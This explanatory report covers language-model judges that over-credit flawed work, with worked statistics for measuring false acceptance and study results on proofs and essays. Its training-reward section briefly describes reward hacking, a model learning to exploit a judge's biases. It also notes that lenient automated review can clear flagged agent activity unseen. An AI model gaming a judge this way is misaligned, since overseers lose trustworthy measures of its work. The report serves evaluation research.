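# Over-crediting by language models: why they accept flawed answers, whether more capable models do it less, and how to correct it

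## What over-crediting is and where it matters

A language model over-credits when it gives flawed work a higher grade than an expert would, or accepts work that an expert would reject. Language models now mark exam answers, check proofs, screen research plans and score the output of other models, and in many tests they are more often too generous than too harsh.

Suppose a five-mark exam question asks why astronauts float inside the International Space Station. A student answers that the station circles the Earth about 400 kilometres up at nearly 28,000 kilometres an hour, that the Earth's gravity no longer acts on the crew at that height, and that nothing therefore pulls them to the floor. The answer is clearly written and the facts about the orbit are right, but the explanation is wrong. Gravity at that height is still almost nine tenths as strong as on the ground, and the crew float because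 they and the station are falling together. A physics teacher would give the answer one mark, for the orbit, while a lenient model would give it four and suggest only that the student add the word "microgravity".

The judge in this case is a language model asked to grade, accept or reject a piece of work. The teacher's single mark is the reference grade, which we compare with the judge's grade. Reference grades usually come from human experts. A reference answer is a sample solution that the examiner may or may not give the judge. Here the judge has over-credited the answer by three marks, and if the pass mark is three, it has also accepted an answer that should fail. One such gap proves little, since experts also disagree with each other, but a judge that repeatedly over-credits flawed answers is a concern.

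Some judges write an assessment and then a grade, while others are models trained to output only a score. People use both kinds because human marking is slow and expensive, and because early results were encouraging. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work by Zheng in which strong judges matched human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. But agreement about which chat answers people prefer is weak evidence of how a judge will grade a confident wrong answer in physics.

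Most judges are general-purpose assistants given an instruction to mark answers. Their makers first pretrain them to predict the next word across a huge body of mostly human-written text. Post-training then turns them into assistants, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) expect human biases to enter through this training. Whether over-crediting also comes from it is a separate question.

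Researchers have no agreed name for the error. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls it "agreeableness bias", *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) calls it "overrating", and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) calls it "leniency bias". *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "optimism bias" when models approve unsound research plans. That term comes from psychology, where it means overestimating the chance of good outcomes and underestimating the chance of bad ones. Here it means a general tendency to judge work, plans or outcomes more favourably than the evidence warrants, and over-crediting is the form it takes in grading.

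The general tendency can appear even when a model isn't grading anything. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asks a model for the chance that a venture succeeds and, separately, for the chance that it fails. If the model puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%, the total is 15 points short of 100%, and the missing points are in the estimate of failure.

The two sets of results give little reason to think that a quick test of this kind could also identify lenient graders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards pessimism in Cho and Koshiyama's test, yet under a standard prompt it approved about 72% of the research plans that Ho and colleagues had labelled unsound based on reviewers' scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaned towards optimism about probabilities but approved only about 35% of those plans.

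### Errors that resemble over-crediting

Several other faults of model judges look like over-crediting on a mark sheet, and some of them cause it.

A judge with central tendency bias gives grades too close to the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) finds this pattern in several earlier studies of model evaluators. Such a judge might give the astronaut answer three marks instead of one, which is over-crediting, and a perfect answer four instead of five. Anyone who looked only at the average grade could miss both mistakes, because one raises the average and the other lowers it.

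A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output, or that of related models, above its merit. This can get a flawed answer accepted, but only if the answer comes from one of those models. General leniency can affect answers from any author. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models scored their own and one another's assessments of the risk that merchants pose to payment companies. When the judges knew which model had written each assessment, their scores were above the consensus of 26 industry experts in 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and author, and 0.46 points above it on average across all pairings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 overrated their own work by more than a full point, but removing self-preference would still have left scores too high in most of the pairings.

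A preference for long answers is one of several biases in which something irrelevant to the task affects the grade. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve, including preferences for citations and for a confident tone. Its running example compares a plain, correct statement that 0.9 is larger than 0.11 with wrong answers embellished in various ways, one of them with a phrase about detailed examination. Such padding produces over-crediting when the answer is flawed, but a judge with no preference for length can still over-credit a short flawed answer.

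Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, leads to over-crediting when the user has revealed that they wrote the work or think well of it. A model that grades anonymous answers in bulk has no user opinion to agree with, so its leniency needs another explanation.

Overconfidence in one's own answer is different from over-crediting, since a judge can also be certain of a grade that is too low. But overconfidence makes over-crediting harder to catch. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether texts were relevant to a search query, and every model showed over 95% confidence in its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones. A rule that sends only the unsure cases to a human would have missed most of those mistakes.

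The format of the task can also hide over-crediting. Many evaluations ask a judge to pick the better of two answers, and if the judge would over-credit both, the ranking comes out the same. Jain and colleagues make a related point about Elo ratings, which rank models by head-to-head wins. These ratings measure relative standing, so a highly ranked model can still be poor at rejecting invalid work.

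Some judges are too strict instead. In a test of legal question answering in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge wrongly rejected answers that human raters had accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted answers the raters had rejected in 0.9%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work by Kundu and Barbosa in which models gave essays lower marks than human markers did. Part of the difference between strict and lenient judges may come from the information they are given. The human raters in the legal test had the official answers to check against. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference answer tend to over-credit wrong answers, while judges that rely on reference answers alone mark down correct answers that the references leave out. Leniency is a common finding, but it still has to be checked for each judge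 and task.

### Where models act as judges

The most familiar use is in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. A program can score multiple-choice questions, but it can't easily judge a paragraph of advice, so developers ask another model to do it. Jain and colleagues consider a software developer who must decide every few weeks whether to switch to a newly released model. A judge that accepts bad outputs makes every candidate look better than it is, and it may overrate some candidates more than others. The developer can easily miss this when bad outputs are rare. Only about 7.5% of the outputs that Jain and colleagues had humans check were invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 90% of the time.

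Published figures can depend on model ratings in the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models now lead, using ratings from its own models. The figure for August was 26%, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a model "leads" when a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch while the model does most of the task. The evidence came from internal records such as Slack messages. The figure would be too high if the rating model credited Claude with leading tasks on which it only collaborated, and too low if the rating model was too strict. To rely on the figure, a reader needs to know how the ratings compare with those of people who did the work.

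False acceptance does more damage when the judge's score is a reward in training than when it is a benchmark result, where a wrongly accepted answer inflates only that result. The model under training writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, including those wrongly accepted. Zhou and colleagues warn of reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the judge's biases instead of improving its work. Random marking errors would partly cancel out over many answers, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues that leniency is a consistent error in one direction, which an optimiser can exploit.

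In education, over-crediting harms the student, who gets four marks and keeps a false belief about gravity. Judges also check the hints that other models write for learners, and when a judge accepts a flawed hint, a beginner ends up looking for a bug that does not exist. The stakes are higher in health. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* is about judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* treats badly set scores in clinical rating as a patient safety issue.

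Research triage is a newer use. Ho and colleagues describe a "first gate" where somebody has to decide, before anyone runs an experiment, whether the proposed design could test the hypothesis. Approving a design with a leaky dataset or the wrong baseline can waste months of labour and a lot of computing. Automated research agents make this worse, since they can generate and run flawed designs with little human oversight. Wrongly rejecting a good idea also does harm, and at this gate it may do more harm than approving a flawed one.

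Finally, models check the work of agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a case in which the judge gave a piece of work four out of five and the human expert gave it two. The paper attributes such cases to judges rewarding tidy naming and helpful comments and giving too little weight to what the code will do when it runs. A defect that the judge wrongly accepts becomes a live fault once the code is running, and there may be no human after the judge to catch it. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those reach a person. If the automated review wrongly clears a case, probably no one will look at it again.

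In most of these settings, the person running the judge is also less likely to hear about over-crediting than under-crediting. A student who deserved four marks and got one will complain, but a student who got too many will not.

### Missing a flaw and forgiving it

Anyone who relies on a lenient judge has to ask whether it misses flaws or finds them and passes the work anyway.

A judge could give the astronaut answer four marks for two different reasons. It might miss the flaw and write a comment about clear reasoning that doesn't mention gravity. Or it might point out that gravity is still strong at 400 kilometres but award four marks anyway because the answer "shows good understanding overall". Missing the flaw is a failure of discrimination, the ability to separate sound answers from flawed ones regardless of how strict the judge is. Forgiving the flaw comes from a low acceptance threshold,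 the amount of evidence of quality the judge requires before it accepts an answer.

Zhou and colleagues draw a related distinction between judgment errors, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess the answer, and judgment biases, where something irrelevant, such as length, sways the judge. A judge that overlooks the false claim about gravity could be making either kind of mistake. A forgiving judge fits neither category well, because it assesses the answer correctly but then gives it a generous mark.

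Which correction is worth trying depends on whether the judge is too lenient or cannot detect the flaw. An instruction to mark strictly may be enough to correct a lenient judge, but a judge that cannot tell the flawed answer from a sound one will respond by marking both down.

A judge's marks are better evidence of which fault it has than its comments are, provided one looks at the marks for sound and flawed answers separately. The comments do help, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that judges which must give the score before the reasons tend to make up reasons to fit the score. A comment that never mentions the flaw is therefore poor evidence about why the mark was high.

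## How to measure over-crediting

Measuring over-crediting means having the judge grade a set of answers that already have reference grades, then counting how many of the flawed ones it accepts. Choosing the answers and getting the reference grades take most of the work and leave the most room for error.

### Running the test

Measuring over-crediting requires answers like those the judge will mark in practice, and enough of them must be flawed. If flawed answers are rare, weaker students or models, or harder questions, can supply more. They should not be drawn from the answers the judge has rejected, because that would leave out the flawed answers it wrongly accepts.

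Experts then grade every answer without seeing the judge's marks. (Cho and Koshiyama's probability test needs no reference grades, but it doesn't measure grading.) For a pass-or-fail test, the experts also need to agree in advance on what counts as flawed, for example any answer to the astronaut question worth less than three marks out of five.

The next step is to run the judge with the same model, instructions and settings as in real use, since its acceptance threshold can depend on all of them. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether a human or an AI had written a text, and told them how common each kind was. Most of the post-trained models changed their answers by more than this information justified. A grading prompt that mentions how well the class usually does might have a similar effect, so a result under one prompt may not hold under another.

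Some of the judge's outputs will contain no usable verdict, as was the case for about 9.7% of outputs in Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback. Treating these outputs as rejections makes the judge look stricter than it is, so it is better to count them separately.

Every other answer falls into one of four groups. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, of which the experts consider 900 sound and 100 flawed.

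| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Flawed answers | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| All answers | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

The true-accept rate is 96% (864 of 900), and the false-accept rate is 75% (75 of 100). These figures are invented but close to what Jain and colleagues found for most of their judges.

The signed error is the judge's score minus the reference grade, averaged over all answers. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark in which judges decide whether a response meets a list of professional criteria, uses this calculation with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In this example, the judge wrongly passes 75 answers and wrongly fails 36, so the signed error is (75 − 36) / 1,000, or +3.9 percentage points. The signed error is also worth calculating separately for flawed and sound answers. It is +75 points for the flawed answers and −4 for the sound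 ones, and the overall figure is small only because few answers are flawed.

*ProfBench* then compares the judge's signed errors on responses from three models and defines a "bias-index" as the largest error minus the smallest. This is a reasonable test of whether the judge treats the models equally, but a judge that inflated all three models' scores by the same amount would get a bias-index of zero, the best possible result.

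### How many flawed answers are enough

The precision of the false-accept rate depends on the number of flawed answers, so adding sound ones doesn't improve it. If a model accepts 75 of 100 flawed answers, the 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, a standard choice for proportions, runs from 66% to 82%. The interval for the true-accept rate, based on 900 sound answers, is narrower, from 94.5% to 97.1%.

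If the sample had contained 20 flawed answers and the judge had accepted 15, the interval would run from 53% to 89%. With 400 flawed answers and 300 accepted, it would run from 71% to 79%. Quadrupling the number of flawed answers roughly halves the interval's width. If 7.5% of the answers in a natural sample are flawed, the share that Jain and colleagues found, an evaluator would need more than 5,300 answers to get 400 flawed ones.

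There is good reason to include more flawed answers than occur naturally. The error rates on sound and flawed answers have separate denominators, so a sample with 300 of each is fine for estimating both. But the pass rate, the agreement rate and the overall signed error depend on the mix, so they need reweighting to match real use.

These intervals assume the answers are independent, but ten answers to one question, or five altered copies of one essay, provide less information than the same number of unrelated answers. Laubrock accounts for this by resampling each human text and the AI texts derived from it as one group. The same approach works for exam answers grouped by question.

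*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating what kind of randomness an interval covers. An interval based on a single run of the judge doesn't show whether the judge would give the same verdicts in another run. If the verdicts vary between runs, evaluators should repeat the whole test a few times and report that variation too.

### Why agreement hides the bias

Many evaluations report how often the judge agrees with the experts. In the example, it agrees on 864 sound answers and 25 flawed ones, an agreement rate of 88.9%. A judge that accepted every answer would agree slightly more often, 90% of the time.

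Very different judges can also have similarly high agreement rates. A more discerning judge might accept 90% of the sound answers and 20% of the flawed ones. It would agree with the experts on 810 sound answers and 80 flawed ones, or 89.0%, which is practically the same as the lenient judge's rate. But it would accept 20 flawed answers instead of 75.

The pass rate is no better as a guide. The experts would pass 90% of the answers, the lenient judge passes 93.9%, and the discerning judge passes 83%. Someone who picked the judge whose pass rate was closer to the experts' would choose the lenient one, because its two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out more fully in this sample.

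Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that shows when this happens. In the terms used here, the expected pass rate is:

pass rate = false-accept rate + (true-accept rate − false-accept rate) × share of sound answers

The lenient judge's pass rate is 75% plus 0.21 times the share of sound answers. If only half the answers are sound, it passes 85.5% of them, an inflation of more than 35 points. At 90% sound the inflation is 3.9 points, and above about 95% the judge starts to understate quality because there are so few flawed answers to over-credit. The signed error from one batch of answers therefore doesn't carry over to a batch of different quality. The two rates are more likely to carry over, provided the kinds of flaw stay similar.

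The number 0.21 in the formula is the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. Any real change in the share of sound answers is multiplied by J in the judge's pass rate. If a new model raises the share of sound answers from 80% to 90%, the lenient judge's pass rate rises by only 2.1 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting J along with the two rates, each with an interval.

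*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in practice. Eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The task should have been easy, because the judges had reference answers and human markers rarely disagreed with each other. Yet some judges that agreed with the humans on over 90% of answers gave scores more than 10 points away from the human scores.

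Llama-3 8B, used as a judge, inflated the scores of all nine models, and the weaker ones gained most. It raised Llama-2 13B Chat's score from 56.5% to 82.75%, but GPT-4 Turbo's only from 91.5% to 97.25%. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 35.5 points to 24. The formula predicts this pattern for a judge that accepts many flawed answers, because weaker models produce more of them.

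Thakur and colleagues recommend Scott's π, which corrects agreement for the amount expected by chance. It separates the lenient judge in the example (about 0.25) from the discerning one (about 0.53). But π counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, so a low value, unlike the two rates, doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict.

### Separating discrimination from the threshold

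A false-accept rate of 75% doesn't show whether the judge fails to detect flaws or detects them and accepts the answer anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint signals, can separate the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) also lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions among its uses.

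The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an overall impression of quality, which we can represent as a number. Sound answers tend to produce higher numbers than flawed ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts every answer whose number is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the judge accepts more answers of both kinds, so the true-accept and false-accept rates rise together. The only way to accept more sound answers and fewer flawed ones is to reduce the overlap.

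The measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. The measure of the threshold is c, its distance from the midpoint between those averages:

d′ = z(true-accept) − z(false-accept)

c = −½[z(true-accept) + z(false-accept)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% gives 0, about 84% gives 1 and about 16% gives −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge doesn't distinguish sound answers from flawed ones, and a negative c means the judge is lenient.

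For the judge in the example, z(96%) is 1.75 and z(75%) is 0.67, which gives a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21. So the judge has limited ability to recognise flawed work, and its threshold for accepting answers is very low. The example has only 100 flawed answers, so these values are uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for d′ is 0.8 to 1.4.

The two numbers also let us predict the effects of stricter marking. If a new instruction moved the threshold to the neutral midpoint and changed nothing else, the judge would accept about 30% of the flawed answers instead of 75%. It would also reject about 266 of the 900 sound answers instead of 36.

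| Judge | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Agreement | Pass rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 96% | 75% | 88.9% | 93.9% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Lenient judge moved to a neutral threshold | 70% | 30% | 70% | 66% | 1.08 | 0 |
| Discerning judge | 90% | 20% | 89.0% | 83.0% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

Moving the threshold lowers agreement by almost 19 points, although the judge recognises flaws just as well as before. Tuning the instructions for agreement on this sample would produce a lenient judge.

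Laubrock's pilot work shows why verdicts alone can be misleading. Four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a human or an AI, and under every prompt each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. The models also rated their confidence, and those ratings can be used to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI message ranks as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a different threshold for calling a message AI would have improved its verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini scored between 0.20 and 0.34, which means that it tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI ones, a problem that changing the threshold cannot fix.

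Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found unequal spreads in all of them, with a larger difference in the models trained to follow instructions than in the base model. Cacioli also found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed both discrimination and the threshold. A modest change in d′ after a change of prompt is therefore weak evidence that the judge has become better or worse at finding flaws.

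A more reliable check is to ask for marks on a scale instead of a verdict. Marks from 0 to 5 allow five possible pass marks, each with its own pair of rates. Plotting the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate for all five gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination without depending on any one pass mark. The curve can also be used to test whether the spreads are equal, which a single pair of rates can't show.

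Extreme rates cause another problem, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. One common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts before calculating the rates. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) tested this fix in simulations. It can distort d′ when the groups differ in size. In the sample of 900 sound and 100 flawed answers, a judge that accepted everything would get a d′ of about 0.68, even though it didn't discriminate between them. With equal groups, it would correctly get 0.

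### An earlier model of leniency

Thakur and colleagues split the judge's behaviour differently. In their model, the judge applies the marking criteria correctly with probability Pc. The rest of the time it ignores the quality of the answer and accepts by default with probability P+, which the paper calls the leniency bias. A judge can therefore accept a flawed answer only by default, while it can accept a sound answer in either way:

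false-accept rate = (1 − Pc) × P+

true-accept rate = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

Subtracting the false-accept rate from the true-accept rate gives Pc, which is Youden's J again. P+ is then the false-accept rate divided by 1 − Pc. For the lenient judge in the example, Pc is 0.21 and P+ is 0.75 / 0.79, or about 0.95. On this account, the judge applies the criteria to about a fifth of the answers and accepts nearly all the others.

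In the formulas in the paper's appendix, the "true positive and true negative rates" are shares of all answers, which are then divided by the share of sound or flawed answers. Entering ordinary rates for this example would give an impossible Pc of 2.57.

Most of the judges in the study had a P+ well above 0.5: 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. An exception was JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, at 0.19. A judge with a high P+ can still have a low false-accept rate if its Pc is also high. GPT-4 Turbo's Pc was 0.87, so it rarely fell back on its default and accepted only about 9% of flawed answers.

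The model's main weakness is that Pc depends on the judge's threshold as well as its discrimination. Stanislaw and Todorov list the difference between the two rates among the measures that mix the two. In the example, moving the lenient judge to a neutral threshold raises Pc from 0.21 to 0.41, while d′ stays at 1.08. The published results may contain a real case. GPT-4 Turbo has a much higher Pc than Llama-2 70B (0.87 against 0.66), but converting their figures into signal detection terms gives both a d′ of roughly 3.1. On that reading, Llama-2 70B had a lower Pc mostly because it was more lenient, not because it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

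Thakur and colleagues support their model by showing that Pc correlates at 0.98 with Scott's π across judges. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both numbers are calculated from the same four counts. A single pair of rates can't show which model is right, since each model has two parameters and can fit any such pair. Running the same judge at several levels of strictness would help. If the difference between its two rates stays constant, the default-acceptance model describes the judge better, and if d′ stays constant, signal detection theory does.

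### Marks on a scale

Many judges give scores instead of right-or-wrong verdicts. Their average signed error can hide over-crediting, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out. The simplest remedy is to plot the experts' grade for each answer on the horizontal axis and the judge's score on the vertical axis. If the judge and the experts agree, the points lie along the diagonal.

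A judge that adds about a mark to everything produces a line above the diagonal and parallel to it. A judge with central tendency produces a flatter line that crosses the diagonal. It might give two marks to answers worth one, three to answers worth three and four to answers worth five. If there are equal numbers of each kind of answer, its average signed error is zero, yet it gives the weakest answers twice the marks they deserve.

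A judge that adds a mark to every answer can't go above five out of five, so its line on the plot also flattens for the best answers. The sign of central tendency is that strong answers fall below the diagonal.

Noise in the reference grades can produce the same flattening. Some of the answers that an expert gave only one mark will have been marked too harshly. An accurate judge would give those answers more marks, and so would appear to over-credit weak work. One check is to have a second expert mark the same answers and plot those marks against the first expert's. If the second expert's line is as flat as the judge's, the flattening probably doesn't come from the judge.

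### Estimating grader and question effects together

The comparison is harder when several judges and experts haven't all marked the same answers. If the experts happened to mark easier questions, their average would be higher even if they were no more generous. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, handles this with a regression that estimates the effects of graders and questions together.

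Their model assumes that behind each mark lies a position on a continuous scale, which a set of cutpoints divides into the possible marks. In the fullest version for marks on a scale, the position is a sum:

position = overall average + grader effect + effect of the model that wrote the answer + question effect + grader-by-question effect

A positive grader effect moves every answer up the scale and makes higher marks more likely. The question effect measures whether a question tends to get high or low marks from all graders, and the last term measures whether a grader is unusually generous on a particular question. The regression also estimates the cutpoints from the data, because the step from five to six marks may be much larger than the step from nine to ten. The same shift can therefore raise one answer by a mark and leave another unchanged.

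The method is Bayesian. It starts from mild assumptions about how large each effect might be, then updates them with the data to give a range of plausible values. If the whole range for the difference between judge and experts is above zero, there is good evidence that the judge is systematically more generous. The method can also treat human and model graders as two groups, so that the estimate for a grader who has given only a few marks draws partly on data from the rest of their group.

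The paper follows an invented researcher who marks answers from 1 to 10 and compares her marks with a model's. In one example, Krippendorff's α, a standard measure of agreement between graders, is below zero, which suggests severe disagreement. When Dubois and colleagues subtract each grader's estimated effect and recalculate α, it is much higher. Most of the disagreement was therefore a consistent difference in generosity, which the original α couldn't distinguish from random marking. The paper demonstrates the method but offers no evidence about real judges, because all its data are simulated. The simulated judge happens to be stricter than the humans.

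*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, to real ratings. Seventeen open-weight language models scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, alongside existing scores from experts and crowd workers. The Rasch model estimates each rater's severity separately from the quality of each summary and the way raters use the scale.

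To measure over-crediting, it is better to estimate a judge's effect separately for weak and strong answers, sorted by another expert's grades, than to estimate a single grader effect. A single effect averages over good and bad answers, so it could be close to zero for a judge with central tendency, which scores weak answers too high and strong ones too low. The question effect in *Skewed Score* doesn't solve this, because a hard question can still have excellent answers.

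### Natural errors and planted ones

Researchers can get flawed answers for the test by collecting real work and having experts find the errors, or by adding an error to sound work.

Natural errors are the ones the judge will encounter in practice, but finding them takes a lot of work. Jain and colleagues needed about 200 person-hours to label the feedback from five models, and only about 330 of the roughly 5,000 comments were invalid.

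Planting errors takes much less work (a later section describes an experiment that does this). The tester knows what is wrong with each answer and can compare the judge's mark for it with the judge's mark for the original, which has nearly the same length and style. But planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. For instance, a number changed in the middle of a calculation may contradict the lines after it in a way that a student's own mistake would not.

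The measured rate of over-crediting depends heavily on the type of flaw tested. In a trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" where the answer was "Edward VI". Its false-accept rate would therefore have been about 2% on a test made by swapping names and about 66% on one made by deleting details. Thakur and colleagues also tried answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". Llama-2 70B accepted a significant number of these, despite its fairly high agreement with humans on ordinary answers.

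For these reasons, the overall false-accept rate is better measured on natural errors. Planted errors are more useful for finding which kinds of flaw the judge accepts, as long as the report gives a separate rate for each kind.

### When the human labels are wrong

The calculations so far treat the experts' grades as correct. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly. But experts make mistakes, and when flawed answers are rare, even a few mistakes can badly distort the false-accept rate.

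Expert grading errors can inflate a judge's measured false-accept rate, especially when few of the answers are flawed. For example, a good judge might accept 96% of sound answers and only 25% of flawed ones. If experts grade 900 sound and 100 flawed answers and mistakenly fail 3% of the sound ones, they add 27 sound answers to the flawed group. The judge accepts about 26 of those 27 and 25 of the 100 that are actually flawed, so its false-accept rate appears to be about 40% (51 of 127) instead of 25%. With 500 sound and 500 flawed answers, the same expert error rate would raise the figure only to about 27%, which is another reason to collect more flawed answers.

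Mistakes in the other direction can make a judge look better than it is. If the experts miss a subtle flaw, they put the answer in the sound group, and a judge that misses it too is scored as correct for accepting it. The answers left in the flawed group then tend to have flaws that are easier to spot.

Some studies check their labels. Thakur and colleagues had three people mark the same 1,200 answers and found that each agreed with the majority about 98.5% of the time. *ProfBench* had 1,127 of its judgments labelled again. Rechecking a random sample from each of the four groups in the table can reveal flaws that both the judge and the experts missed. Rechecking only the answers on which they disagree takes less effort, but it can't reveal those flaws, and it can only change the labels in the judge's favour.

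## What happens when models mark proofs and student work

Researchers have compared how language models and human experts mark mathematical proofs and undergraduate essays. On proofs, most model judges accept flawed arguments more often than they reject sound ones. On essays, models give weak work higher marks than experts do and strong work lower marks, so whether a model looks generous or harsh can depend on how strong the class is.

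### University-level proofs

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, had seven language models judge proofs at late undergraduate or early graduate level. They took 272 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams, covering ten fields including analysis, combinatorics and graph theory, and reworded them so that models would be less likely to recognise them. Five models then tried to prove each one, producing more than 1,300 proofs.

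Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading these proofs. Each expert graded only problems from their own area and gave each proof a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, a score that allows small gaps in exposition but no logical errors. The experts gave full credit to any complete proof, even if it used a different approach from the reference solution.

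The judges used two rubrics. The expert rubric, which the human graders also used, lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric imitates undergraduate marking and deducts marks for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both rubrics, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them to match their own standards.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Maverick accepted 74.8% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and its overall pass rate implies that it also accepted about 97.5% of the sound ones. These rates are almost the same as those Jain and colleagues found for judges of programming feedback. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge in the study, still accepted 38.0% of the flawed proofs. There were roughly 440 flawed proofs, so the 95% interval for that rate is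 about 34% to 43%, and it would be somewhat wider if it accounted for up to five proofs sharing a problem.

DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of proofs, the closest of any judge to the experts' 67.7%, but only because its wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancelled out. Out of 1,000 proofs with the same mix of sound and flawed work, the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 39.6% of flawed proofs, so it would wrongly pass 128 of the 323. It rejected 12.3% of sound proofs, the highest rate of any judge, so it would wrongly fail 83 of the 677. It would therefore pass 677 − 83 + 128 = 722 proofs. Its pass rate would be only 4.5 points too high, but 211 of its 1,000 verdicts would be wrong, and more than one in six of the proofs it passed would be flawed.

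In signal detection terms, DeepSeek-V3 and Maverick seem to differ mainly in strictness. They distinguish sound proofs from flawed ones almost equally well (d′ is about 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.3 for Maverick), but Maverick's threshold for accepting a proof is far lower (c is −1.3, against −0.4 for DeepSeek-V3). If Maverick had DeepSeek-V3's threshold, we would expect it to accept about 42% of flawed proofs and 86% of sound ones, which is close to DeepSeek-V3's actual rates.

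GPT-5.2 Pro has a somewhat higher d′ of 1.7, but a stricter threshold alone wouldn't make it a safe judge. At a neutral threshold, it would accept about 20% of flawed proofs instead of 38%, but reject about 20% of sound proofs instead of 9%. Both estimates assume equal spreads for sound and flawed proofs.

### Differences between mathematical fields

The paper's abstract gives each judge's average score inflation in the field where that judge inflated scores most, so the figures are higher than the averages over all fields. On a scale from 0 to 1, the abstract's figures are +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, +0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, +0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and +0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen and Maverick inflated scores most in combinatorics.

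In other fields, some judges were harsher than the experts. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 below the experts on average, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 below. In algorithms, Grok 4 was 0.07 below and Gemini 3 Pro was 0.05 below. Someone who tested DeepSeek-V3 only on complex analysis would conclude that it was too strict.

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accept unstated steps in standard contour integrals (a routine technique in complex analysis), while the judges require every step to be written out. They think that in combinatorics the judges reward arguments that look rigorous but contain errors.

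The share of flawed proofs in each field probably explains some of the difference too. Combinatorics was hard for the models that wrote the proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed 9.1%. More flawed proofs mean more inflation, even from a judge whose false-accept rate is the same in every field. In complex analysis the best models solved almost everything. A judge can hardly over-credit a proof that deserves full marks, so most of the judge's mistakes there will lower the average score. Comparing false-accept rates field by field would show whether the judges are really worse at spotting errors in combinatorics.

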